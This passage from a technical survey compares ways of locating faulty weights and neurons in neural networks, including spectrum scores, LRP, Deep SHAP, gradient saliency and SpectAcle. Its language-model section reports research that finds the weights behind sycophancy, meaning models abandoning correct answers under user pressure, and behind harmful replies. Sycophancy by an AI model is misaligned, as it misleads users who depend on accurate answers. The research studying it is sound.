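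*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) shares relevance only among positive contributions. The connection that contributes 5 then gets all of the relevance of 2, and the other gets none. This rule preserves the total relevance at every layer, but it ignores weights that lower a neuron's activation. That is a serious omission for fault localisation, because an error can arise when a weight suppresses the right label.

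Relevance passes through the network's internal parts on its way to the input, so it already provides scores for them. A neuron's score is the total relevance it receives, and the relevance that passes along a connection can serve as a score for that connection's weight. In a ReLU network with ε at zero, this amount equals the weight times the gradient of the network's output with respect to that weight. This is because an active neuron's relevance equals its own output times the gradient of the network's output with respect to it, and dividing by $z_j$ cancels the neuron's output. LRP therefore provides information beyond weight times gradient only when it uses one of the other rules.

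Yeom and colleagues used relevance to prune image classifiers, making the networks smaller by removing the least relevant filters, the small sets of weights that a convolutional network applies across an image. Relevance worked better than weight size, gradients or a first-order estimate when they could not retrain the network afterwards. Someone looking for faults would instead inspect the parts with the most relevance for the wrong label. *An accuracy-aware extension* warns that removing some filters changes the relevance of those that remain, which matters for both uses. *CRANE* (2026) applied LRP to language models to find neurons that matter for particular languages.

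### Deep SHAP

Integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values, which come from game theory, can all divide the same output differently. The Shapley calculation adds the input variables one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each makes to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with integrated gradients, their own method, on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to it. In the Shapley calculation, the output changes only when the second variable is added, so each variable gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

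Integrated gradients once seemed better justified than other methods because it was thought to be the only one that satisfied certain reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of requirements. These results don't show which attribution method is best for finding a fault, because different requirements can single out different methods.

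Going through every order is impossible for an image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes a shortcut, Deep SHAP, which builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the actual input and on a reference input. For each component, it divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier. When the input to $\min(x,1)$ changes from 0 to 2, the output changes by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives back the output change of 1. DeepLIFT then combines the multipliers backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation combines gradients. Deep SHAP keeps this procedure but derives the multipliers from Shapley values of the small components, with the average input as the reference.

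A neuron's score is its change from the reference times its multiplier. A weight's score can be $w_{ij}(o_i-o_i^{\text{ref}})$ times the multiplier of the sum the weight feeds into. A weight then scores zero if neuron $i$ has the same output on the input and the reference, no matter how wrong the weight is. The method could therefore miss a weight that pushes every output in the wrong direction.

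Deep SHAP treats the input variables as independent and the network as linear, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that DeepLIFT's approximations give biased estimates of Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. This objection is strong when the aim is to explain which pixels mattered, but weaker for weights, because the two networks have different weights.

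### Parameter-space saliency

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used loss gradients to look for the weights that cause an error. For a misclassified image with a known label, they calculated the absolute value of the loss gradient with respect to every weight. The image must come from outside the training data, because training has already brought the gradients on training examples close to zero.

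The method then averages the values within each filter, since filters tend to specialise in particular shapes or textures. It therefore ranks filters rather than individual weights, and one bad weight among the several hundred in a filter would hardly change the average. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the ranking doesn't show whether a weight should go up or down.

In the raw averages, filters in early layers almost always come out on top. Levin and colleagues suggest several reasons, among them that early filters respond to edges and textures found in most images and that their effects accumulate through the later layers. To correct for this, they compare each filter with itself on other images. If $\bar s_k$ is filter $k$'s average saliency on the image in question, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that average over a whole validation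 set, the final score is

$$\hat s_k=\frac{\bar s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose an early filter has a saliency of 0.50 on this image, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so its score is 1. A later filter with a saliency of 0.05, and a mean and standard deviation of 0.01 each, scores 4 and ranks higher. This normalisation plays much the same part as the passing tests in a spectrum, because it lowers the rank of filters that are important for every image.

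Misclassified images had higher scores on average than correctly classified ones, especially in deeper layers. Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning, but the evidence is weak because the loss gradient grows with the error by construction.

#### Switching filters off

Their main tests used ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and all the images in the ImageNet validation set that it misclassified. For each image, they switched off up to 100 of the most salient filters. They compared this with switching off the same number of random or least salient filters.

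| Test on misclassified images | Most salient filters | Random filters |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence in the wrong label, up to 100 filters off | up to 30% | about 7% |
| Confidence in the right label | highest with about 20 off | rose much more slowly |
| Errors corrected | 12% with about 30 off | fewer at any number up to 100 |

Switching off the least salient filters had almost no effect on confidence. When more than about 30 salient filters were switched off, the share of corrected errors fell again, presumably because the network was losing filters it needed.

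The fall in confidence, like DeepFault's altered images, shows only that the filters influence the decision. Switching off salient filters also reduced confidence when Levin and colleagues repeated the test on correctly classified images. The corrected errors are better evidence that the filters are faulty, but even the best setting corrected only 12% of errors. Each correction also used a different set of filters, chosen using that image's correct label, so the 12% does not measure how much a single repair would improve the network.

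#### Fine-tuning on one image

In a second experiment, Levin and colleagues changed the filters instead of removing them. They took one gradient step on a single misclassified image, adjusting no more than about 1% of the filters, and repeated this separately for more than 10,000 images. Adjusting the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as adjusting the whole network. They scaled the steps so that random and least salient filters changed by a comparable amount. Even so, success on the image used for the step largely follows from choosing salient filters, because a step along large gradients lowers the loss faster.

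Each training image was matched with the ten misclassified images that had the most similar saliency scores in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set. The step had not used these images or their labels, yet it corrected more of them when it adjusted salient filters than when it adjusted random ones. This suggests that the model often misclassifies images with similar scores for related reasons. One group contained beagles misclassified as basset hounds and basset hounds misclassified as beagles, in photographs taken from above or without the legs, whose length distinguishes the breeds.

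Because the scores have no sign, such a group can contain opposite errors, and a step that makes "beagle" more likely reduces some of them and worsens others. The average still improved, but all the neighbours were images that the network already got wrong, so this comparison could not reveal damage to correct answers. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning introduced new errors. Arachne, the repair method described earlier, also uses loss gradients to choose weights.

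#### From filters back to the image

Levin and colleagues also traced salient filters back to the pixels that made them salient. In one picture of a great white shark, which ResNet-50 mislabelled as a killer whale, these pixels belonged mainly to a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone didn't correct the label, but covering all the most salient areas did. When they pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark pictures, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. Killer whales in ImageNet often appear near man-made structures, so the network may have learned to associate the two. If so, the filters had learned a real pattern in the training data, and the fault was the network's reliance on it.

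### Attributing behaviour to weights in language models

Levin and colleagues had only preliminary results for language models, but several groups have since scored individual weights in models with billions of them. Shapira and colleagues looked for weights behind sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer because the user doubts it or suggests a wrong one. They collected 512 sycophantic replies each from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and calculated signed weight-times-gradient scores. Their loss measured how unlikely the model was to give the sycophantic reply, so a weight supports sycophancy if removing it is expected to raise the loss.

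Shapira and colleagues used a second set of examples, with ordinary questions and instructions, to protect other abilities. They averaged the absolute scores over these examples and excluded the weights with the highest averages. They then set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and phrasings, and performance on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original.

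However, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only replies to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. The removed weights therefore also had a useful function, so calling them faulty would be misleading. The protected examples did not prevent this damage because none of them involved updating an answer.

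Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used nearly the same procedure on harmful replies. Removing at most 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced such replies, but made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. When they tried the method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from other abilities, so whether the method works depends partly on the behaviour. They also caution that the weights they identified are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

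#### Important weights and faulty weights

A high score can identify a weight that the model needs to function. Datta and colleagues ranked weights by the estimated effect of removing them and set those with extreme scores to zero. Zeroing about 1,500 of the three billion weights in LLaMA3.2-3B reduced accuracy on most tests almost to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or size alone did much less harm.

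According to the estimate, removing the weights with the highest scores should raise the loss, and removing those with the lowest should reduce it. In their experiments, removing either group made the models collapse. The scores identified weights to which the models were extremely sensitive, but the sign of a score did not predict whether removing the weight would help.

Most parts of a large network have effects too small to measure separately. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) switched off hidden neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the change in loss directly, without using gradients. The typical effect of one neuron was smaller than the numerical noise. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100. In 90% of the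 groups, the effect of removing all 100 neurons together had the opposite sign to the sum of their separate effects.

This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' result that repeating the selection with new examples recovered 70–85% of the same weights. But they selected only the thousand most extreme weights out of billions, whereas Mishra compared whole rankings. The most extreme weights can stay largely the same even when the order of the rest is mostly noise.

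Mishra also found that the choice of loss can ruin a ranking. A reasoning model usually states its answer in its reasoning before writing the final answer, so the loss on the final answer is almost zero and scores based on that loss contain little information. Pruning with these scores left two models about 28 and 32 percentage points less accurate than pruning with scores based on the reasoning.

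#### Alternatives to scoring weights one by one

Some methods avoid the backward pass, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) starts from a score that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the signals it receives. This score takes little compute, but like the contribution $w_{ij}o_i$, it does not reflect what happens later in the network.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead use more computation to learn a ranking by training. At each step they keep a randomly chosen number of top-ranked parts, replace the values of the others, partly or wholly, with those from a comparison run, and adjust the ranking to preserve the model's behaviour. The first training step amounts to a gradient attribution, and further steps can correct it using the effects of changing many parts together. On a benchmark for locating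 the parts of language models that perform a task, their method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. On a separate measure that rewards finding small sets of parts, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better.

The same method can compare a model before and after fine-tuning, with the earlier version serving as the reference that a single network lacks. Arora and colleagues restored 1% of one model's weights to their earlier values, which removed a behaviour that fine-tuning had added and largely preserved other abilities. Using gradients to choose which weights to restore did more damage.

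A single weight may also be the wrong unit for localising faults. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, so one weight can belong partly to several of them. They train these matrices so that only a few are necessary for any given input, and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. They applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters and changed one of its behaviours by editing the simple matrices by hand.

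## The same network ranked both ways

Spectra and gradients computed from the same tests can rank a network's weights in opposite orders. A network with two weights can show how this happens.

### Ochiai as a cosine

A neuron's hit vector $h$ has a 1 for each test with a hit and a 0 for each test without one. The failure vector $e$ has a 1 for each failing test and a 0 for each passing one. *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2007) describes the failure vector as the record of a hypothetical part of the program that is responsible for every error. Localisation then means finding the real part whose vector most resembles $e$.

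A standard measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product of $h$ and $e$ is the number of failing tests with a hit, $ef$. The length of a vector of ones and zeros is the square root of the number of ones. With $F$ failing tests, this gives

$$\cos(h,e)=\frac{h\cdot e}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}=\frac{ef}{\sqrt{(ef+ep)\,F}},$$

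which is the Ochiai formula. In the earlier ten-test example, neuron A is active in three of the four failing tests and one of the six passing tests, and neuron B is active in all ten. A's cosine is $3/(2\times 2)=0.75$, and B's is $4/(\sqrt{10}\times 2)=0.63$.

A score of 1 requires a hit in every failing test and in no passing test, but faulty code can run without causing a failure. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts fractions but mistakenly swaps only their numerators. The faulty block ran in three of six tests, and only one of the three failed. The other two passed, one because the denominators were equal and the other because later swaps undid the damage. The block's Ochiai score was only 0.58, but still the highest.

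Across 120 faulty versions of small C programs, Ochiai was on average at least as accurate as Tarantula and Jaccard for every program. A later paper, *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues, 2009), attributes this to Ochiai's greater sensitivity to failing tests. Faulty code can also run in passing tests, so they are weaker evidence than failing tests, which always involve a fault. Like the reasoning behind Op2, this reasoning suits a program with a single bug better than a network.

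The cosine measures overlap, which is weaker evidence than correlation. A correlation first subtracts each vector's mean. B is active in every test, so its hit vector would then contain only zeros, and its activity gives no information about which tests fail. Ochiai does not subtract the means, so B scores 0.63, the square root of the failure rate ($\sqrt{0.4}$), as would any other neuron that is always active.

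### The gradient reverses the order

Suppose A and B feed a single output neuron that only adds its inputs. A outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and B always outputs 2. The loss on each test is half the squared error, where the error is the output minus its target. The output is 1 too high on the four failing tests and exactly right on the six passing ones.

On each test, the gradient for a weight is the error times the output of the neuron that the weight comes from. Over all ten tests, the gradients add up to 3 for A's weight and $4\times 2=8$ for B's. The gradient therefore ranks B first, whereas Ochiai ranks A first.

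The summed gradient is the dot product $r\cdot o$, where $r$ is the vector of errors and $o$ is the vector of a neuron's outputs. Ochiai is the same dot product with failures in place of errors and hits in place of outputs, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The gradient isn't divided by these lengths, so neurons that fire often or strongly score higher. Even if B's output were only 1, it would still come first, with a score of 4 against A's 3. Dividing each gradient by the lengths of $r$ and $o$ gives the Ochiai scores, 0.75 for A and 0.63 for B.

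In a deeper network, the two scores also differ because Ochiai compares every neuron with the same failure vector, while backpropagation calculates a separate error signal for each neuron that reflects its effect on the output.

B's activity in the six passing tests lengthens its hit vector, so the division gives it a lower Ochiai score. That activity doesn't affect B's loss gradient, because the error on those tests is zero.

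Levin and colleagues' standardised saliency only partly makes up for this. It compares the size of a gradient on one test with its mean and standard deviation over all tests, and it works for single weights as well as filters. For A's weight, the absolute gradient is 1 on three tests and 0 on seven, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46. For B's weight, it is 2 on four tests and 0 on six, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.98.

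| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.75 | 0.63 | A |
| Summed loss gradient | 3 | 8 | B |
| Standardised saliency on the three failing tests where A fires | 1.53 | 1.22 | A |
| Standardised saliency averaged over all four failing tests | 0.98 | 1.22 | B |

On the fourth failing test, A is inactive and scores −0.65, which lowers its average. B is active on every test, but its weight has a gradient only on the failing ones, so standardising doesn't reveal that B is always active. In a classifier with a softmax output, the gradients on passing tests are usually small instead of zero, but the problem is much the same.

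### Which weight to change

Lowering A's weight by 1 lowers the output by 1 on the four tests where A fires. This fixes three failing tests and breaks one passing test, so the total loss falls from 2 to 1. Lowering B's weight by 0.5 lowers the output by 1 on all ten tests. This fixes all four failing tests but breaks all six passing ones, so the loss rises from 2 to 3. Ochiai, which ranks A first, is therefore the better guide for corrections of this size.

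For very small changes, the gradient is right. Lowering B's weight by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.60, and lowering A's by the same amount reduces it by only 0.28. B keeps this advantage until the change reaches about 0.28, after which A's weight is the better one to lower. The exact change in loss from lowering a weight by $d$ is

$$\Delta L=-(r\cdot o)\,d+\tfrac12\,(o\cdot o)\,d^2 .$$

The first term uses the gradient. The second uses the sum of squared outputs over all tests, which is 4 for A and 40 for B. B's activity on passing tests therefore affects the loss only through this second-order term.

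The formula also gives the best change to each weight. Lowering A's weight by 0.75 removes 56% of the loss, and lowering B's by 0.2 removes 40%. These percentages are the squares of the two Ochiai scores. They match exactly only because the output is a plain sum, each neuron has only one nonzero output value, and all the errors have the same size and direction. Weights deep inside a classifier don't meet these conditions, so the example doesn't show that Ochiai would be the better guide there.

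In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the second-order term to identify unreliable gradient estimates. They study the effect of replacing activations in language models, but the same calculation works for weights. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, so a higher score means a less reliable estimate. Lowering A's weight by 1 gives a score of $2/3\approx0.67$, and lowering B's by 0.5 gives $5/4=1.25$. A score above 1 means that the second-order term can reverse the prediction. For B, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 4, but it rises by 1.

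In a real network, this check has to include everything after the component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the network's output. The second-order term takes one extra backward pass to calculate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that split the change into five steps reduced the estimation error by up to 82%.

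### Shared and separate blind spots

Unlike spectra, signed gradients can cancel across tests. Suppose A fires on all four failing tests, and the output is 1 too high on two of them and 1 too low on the other two. A's summed gradient is then zero, but Ochiai would still give A a high score because the failure vector doesn't record the direction of an error. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) measures a weight's importance by the average of its squared gradients, known as empirical Fisher information. Squaring prevents cancellation but discards the sign, as taking absolute values does.

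Cancellation can also happen within a single test, when a component affects the output through several routes with opposite effects. *AtP* (2024), a paper on finding the components behind a language model's behaviour, reports that two of the components whose importance the gradient underestimated most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so other routes must have offset most of the direct effect. When two large effects nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating either one can hide the difference between them. Blocking the gradient at one later layer at a time disrupted the cancellation and recovered many of the missed neurons.

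Neurons that are always active are a problem for both families. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011) point out in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization* that finding the cause of a program's failure requires some tests that run a statement and some that don't. B is active in every test, so its spectrum cannot show whether its activity makes a difference. The gradient distinguishes between always-active neurons, but it can overrate them because it largely ignores the passing tests. The output neuron's bias is an extreme case, since it acts like a weight on an input that is always 1. Its gradient is therefore 4, higher than A's. A neuron spectrum has no entry for a bias. Abreu and colleagues had a similar problem with programs and excluded two versions whose faults lay outside any block of code, such as in the initial value of a global variable.

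Both families can miss a ReLU neuron that is wrongly off. Suppose a neuron fires correctly on the six passing tests, but a large negative incoming weight stops it from firing on the four failing tests, where it should. Then $ef=0$, so its Ochiai score is zero. On the failing tests, its incoming weights have zero gradients, as described earlier, and its outgoing weights do too because the neuron outputs zero. On the passing tests, there is no error to produce a gradient. The weight that most needs changing therefore comes last in both rankings.

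The spectrum still contains the evidence, because the neuron is inactive in all four failing tests and in none of the passing ones. Counting inactivity as a hit would raise its Ochiai score from 0 to 1. This doesn't help with a neuron that is off in every test, which would get the same score as B. The gradient at the weight's current value contains no comparable evidence. Getting it would require moving the weight far enough to switch the neuron on, as integrated gradients can.

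Neither score can separate neurons that always fire together. Suppose A has a twin that gives the same output on every test, and someone raises one of their two outgoing weights by 1. The errors are the same whichever weight was raised, and the two neurons have the same spectra and gradients. Lowering either weight by 1 would repair the network, but lowering both by 1 would make the output too low. Only a test on which the twins behave differently could show which weight had changed.

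Scores calculated one neuron at a time can therefore be misleading when several neurons are changed at once. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) simplified an image classifier by replacing neurons with constants. Choosing the best constant for each neuron separately ignored interactions between neurons. Recalculating the scores during replacement raised the agreement between the simplified and original networks from 58.4% to 61.4% in tests that swapped in neuron outputs from other images.

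### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

A good measure of fault should give the same result for two networks that behave identically, which is easy to check with the rescaling described earlier. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the general form of this rescaling, which multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divides its outgoing weights by $c$.

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the gradients of the incoming weights are then divided by $c$ and those of the outgoing weights multiplied by $c$. This holds at any depth and for any differentiable loss that depends only on the network's outputs, as long as the network has no normalisation layers. The effects on the other scores follow from these rules.

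| Score | Effect of rescaling by $c$ |
|---|---|
| Spectrum with a threshold of zero | None |
| Spectrum with a fixed positive threshold | Hits can appear or disappear |
| Loss gradient | Divided by $c$ for incoming weights, multiplied by $c$ for outgoing ones |
| Squared gradient | Divided or multiplied by $c^2$ |
| Weight times gradient | None |
| Contribution $w_{ij}o_i$ | Multiplied by $c$ for incoming weights, none for outgoing ones |
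| Standardised saliency of a single weight | None |

If B is a ReLU neuron, rescaling it with $c=1/4$ reduces its output from 2 to 0.5 and makes its outgoing weight four times as large. The gradient of that weight falls from 8 to 2, below A's 3, so the gradient now ranks A first even though the network's outputs are unchanged. With a hit threshold of 0.75, B would go from always active to never active, and its Ochiai score would fall from 0.63 to 0.

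Standardised saliency is unaffected because the gradient, its mean and its standard deviation all change by the same factor. This is only partly true for whole filters. Rescaling one filter multiplies all its own gradients by the same factor but changes only some of the gradients in each filter of the next layer, so the averages for those later filters can change in ways that standardising doesn't correct.

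To test how much rescaling can disrupt a ranking, Asiaee rescaled the last hidden layer of an image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared which half of the neurons each score would keep before and after. When neurons were ranked by how much their outputs vary, the overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either, was 0.35. Random selection gave 0.33. Multiplying this variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights gave an overlap of 1. Asiaee didn't test spectra or loss gradients, but any score that depends on a neuron's scale has the same weakness.

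A score can be wrong even if rescaling doesn't change it. If A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, weight times gradient gives 6 for A and 8 for B, so it still ranks B first however either neuron is rescaled.

The plain gradient is also worth keeping, because gradient descent itself depends on scale. *Hidden Gauge* calculates that rescaling a neuron with $c=1/4$ makes the direction of its incoming weights change 16 times as fast at that point in training. In an experiment with eight neurons and two features to learn, changing only the neurons' scales changed which ones learned the features, even though the network's initial function was the same. The plain gradient is therefore the right score for predicting which weights a step of gradient descent will change most, but a poor one for finding which part of the network's function is at fault.

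### Association, sensitivity and causation

Abreu and colleagues say that spectrum-based localisation relies on "statistical coincidences" between failures and activity, and that this limits its accuracy. One reason is confounding, in which a common cause makes two things occur together. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) gives the example of a bug in Google's Closure Compiler. A condition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other variables and conditions, most likely because of confounding. The condition determines whether the code inside its branch runs, so correct code there can look suspicious.

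When Küçük and colleagues adjusted for the values and conditions that influence each part of the program, the faulty condition rose from 17th place to fifth. When they then left the faulty condition out of the adjustment for a correct loop condition inside the branch, the correct condition ranked above the faulty one. The survey *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) reports that such methods improved fault localisation on average.

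Confounding can occur in a network too. If an early neuron responds to the wrong feature and activates A, A's hits will match the failures even if A's own weights are fine. Adjusting for it is harder because the previous layer's outputs determine whether A fires. Two tests with the same outputs in that layer always produce the same activity in A, so a full adjustment leaves no tests to compare. This violates the requirement that the survey calls positivity.

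A neuron's activity can also be associated with failures without affecting the output. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the four failing tests, and all its outgoing weights are zero. Its Ochiai score is 1, but the gradients of its incoming weights are zero, which correctly shows that adjusting them would not change the output.

A loss gradient is causal in a narrow sense, since it gives the effect of slightly changing one weight while everything else stays the same. But changing a weight can reduce an error that the weight didn't cause. In the ten-test example, a small decrease in B's weight reduces the loss more than the same decrease in A's, yet B behaves identically in failing and passing tests. A's weight, which Ochiai ranks first, isn't the cause either. If it were simply 1 too high, the output would be too high on all four tests where A fires, but one of those tests passes. No change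 to a single weight corrects every failure in the example without breaking a passing test.

Rerunning the network on the same input with one weight changed shows what that change does, with no need to adjust for confounding. However, this establishes causes only within the network's computation. Asiaee likewise cautions that interventions on neurons do not identify causes in the outside world. In the earlier case of the mislabelled shark, changing a weight may correct the label, but the weight probably has its value because of the training photographs.

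## Spectra built from attribution scores

Attribution scores can be used to count a weight as in use, and record a hit for it, only when it has a large effect on the output.

Lyu and colleagues use this approach in SpectAcle, which looks for faulty weights in networks that control machines. As in Tactical, the oracle is a safety specification for whole runs, so individual decisions have no labels from which to calculate a loss and its gradient. SpectAcle instead uses the gradient of the network's output, which can be calculated without knowing the correct decision. It uses this gradient to identify the weights that influenced a decision, and the counts to measure whether such decisions tend to come before a violation.

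### Forward impact

If $y$ is the controller's output, such as a car's acceleration, SpectAcle scores each weight at each moment by its forward impact:

$$\text{forward impact}(w_{ij})=\left|\frac{w_{ij}o_i}{\sum_m |w_{mj}o_m|}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_j}\right| .$$

The fraction is the weight's share of everything that arrives at neuron $j$, and the derivative is the rate at which the neuron's output changes the controller's output. If a neuron receives 3 through one weight and −1 through another, the shares are 0.75 and −0.25, and a derivative of 0.4 gives forward impacts of 0.3 and 0.1. The measure comes from Arachne, which uses a simpler form of it.

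The absolute values in the denominator keep every share between −1 and 1. Contributions of 5 and −4 have shares of 0.56 and −0.44, whereas they produced relevances of 10 and −8 in the earlier example of layer-wise relevance propagation.

For an active ReLU neuron, forward impact is the absolute value of weight times output gradient, divided by the total size of the neuron's incoming contributions. This division can rank a weight above another whose removal would change the output more. Suppose two active neurons both affect the output at a rate of 1. One receives contributions with a total size of 10, of which weight P supplies 1. The other receives a total of 0.1, of which weight Q supplies 0.05. As long as both neurons stay on, removing P changes the output by 1 and removing Q changes it by 0.05. But P has a forward impact of 0.1 and Q has 0.5, so Q ranks higher. For the same reason, rescaling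 a ReLU neuron by $c$ divides the forward impact of its incoming weights by $c$.

Forward impact has an advantage over the loss gradient when a ReLU neuron is off. Its formula uses the derivative with respect to the neuron's output, which leaves out the zero slope of the neuron's own activation function. A large negative weight that switches the neuron off can therefore have a high forward impact even though its loss gradient is zero. The neuron's outgoing weights have zero forward impact because the neuron outputs zero. Lyu and colleagues leave failures caused by inactive neurons to future work.

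### From forward impact to a spectrum

A controller makes a decision at every time step of a run, and at each step SpectAcle ranks the weights leading into each hidden layer by forward impact and gives each of the top *k* a hit. Hits accumulate over the run, so a weight that is influential throughout gets many more than one that is influential only briefly. Tactical gives a neuron at most one hit per run.

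SpectAcle counts only the steps before the violation in a failing run. It gives these steps extra weight so that short failing runs don't count for less than full-length passing ones. If a violation starts five seconds into a 50-second run, each step before it counts ten times. This corrects the shortage of failing hits described earlier for Tactical.

Another bias remains because failing runs cover only the start of the scenario. Suppose a weight is among the top *k* for the first five seconds of every run, failing or passing, and never afterwards. If all violations start at five seconds, the weight has a hit in 100% of the counted time in failing runs but only 10% in passing runs. It looks highly suspicious even though it behaves identically in both. Comparing failing runs with only the first five seconds of passing runs would avoid this.

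SpectAcle has two versions, which differ in how they treat the steps before a violation. One counts them all equally. The other uses a Hamming window, a curve from signal processing that gives later steps more weight:

$$\Omega(t)=0.54-0.46\cos(\pi t/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the violation starts. The value rises from 0.08 at the start of the run to 0.54 halfway and 1 at the violation. The scaling then adjusts the total so that a failing run still counts as much as a passing one.

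### An example with two weights

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the method with two weights in the same layer and *k* = 1. A passing run has four steps. A failing run violates the specification at its third step, so SpectAcle counts three steps and multiplies each by 4/3.

| | Forward impact, passing run | Forward impact, failing run | ep | np | ef | nf | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
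| Weight 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.9, 2.3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Weight 1 has the larger forward impact at three of the four passing steps and at none of the failing ones. Its $ef$ is zero, so its Jaccard score is $0/(0+4+3)=0$. Weight 2 has a hit at all three failing steps, which count as four after scaling, and at one passing step. Its score is $4/(4+0+1)=0.8$, so SpectAcle returns weight 2 as the suspect.

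The top-*k* rule makes the difference between the weights much clearer. If any forward impact above zero counted as a hit, weight 1 would have a hit at every step but one and weight 2 at every step, giving Jaccard scores of 0.33 and 0.50.

The rule also discards the size of each impact. Weight 2's impact of 2.3 just before the violation counts as one hit, as does its impact of 0.4 at the start. Because only *k* weights can have a hit at once, a weight's spectrum also depends on the impacts of the other weights. A fault that makes one weight more influential can push sound weights out of the top *k* and change their scores.

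### Tests on 6,067 faulty controllers

The experiments used four simulated systems: adaptive cruise control, an engine fuel controller, a steam condenser and a water tank. Lyu and colleagues paired nine neural controllers with specifications to get 13 test cases, each with 100 test runs. The original controllers passed every run. The controllers had between 18 and 675 weights. For the eight that are not recurrent, this count includes only weights between hidden layers, so no fault could be in a weight from the input or into the output.

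To plant a fault, the researchers replaced one weight with a random value from the range of the original weights, widened by 50%. They tried up to 20 values for each weight and kept a change if between 10% and 90% of the runs still passed. They then made controllers with up to five faults, mostly by combining single faults, and kept a combination only if it failed more runs than its parts did.

| Planted faults | Faulty controllers |
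|---|---|
| 1 | 574 |
| 2 | 1,887 |
| 3 | 1,471 |
| 4 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 940 |

The detection rate is the share of planted faults that appear in SpectAcle's list of suspects, averaged over the faulty controllers. It rises with the length of the list, so Lyu and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of detection rate against list length, for lists of up to 20% of the weights. Random choice gives areas close to 0.10, the detection rate it should average over these lengths, so the areas can be read as average detection rates.

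The next table shows the results for SpectAcle with the Hamming window, the Kulczynski2 formula and *k* set to 20% of the number of weights that ever had a positive forward impact. The plain activation rule is the same method, except that any positive forward impact counts as a hit. Random choice detected 10–11% of the faults in every case.

| Controller and specification | Weights | Top-*k* rule (%) | Plain activation rule (%) |
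|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1: keep distance, limit speed | 200 | 21 | 10 |
| Cruise control 1: recover distance within 5 s | 200 | 31 | 21 |
| Cruise control 2: keep distance, limit speed | 450 | 18 | 19 |
| Cruise control 2: recover distance within 5 s | 450 | 15 | 27 |
| Fuel control 1: limit deviation | 450 | 22 | 17 |
| Fuel control 1: correct deviation within 1.5 s | 450 | 18 | 15 |
| Fuel control 2: limit deviation | 675 | 37 | 26 |
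| Fuel control 2: correct deviation within 1.5 s | 675 | 28 | 19 |
| Steam condenser 1 | 300 | 35 | 22 |
| Steam condenser 2 | 675 | 61 | 27 |
| Steam condenser, recurrent | 18 | 60 | 13 |
| Water tank 1 | 50 | 23 | 17 |
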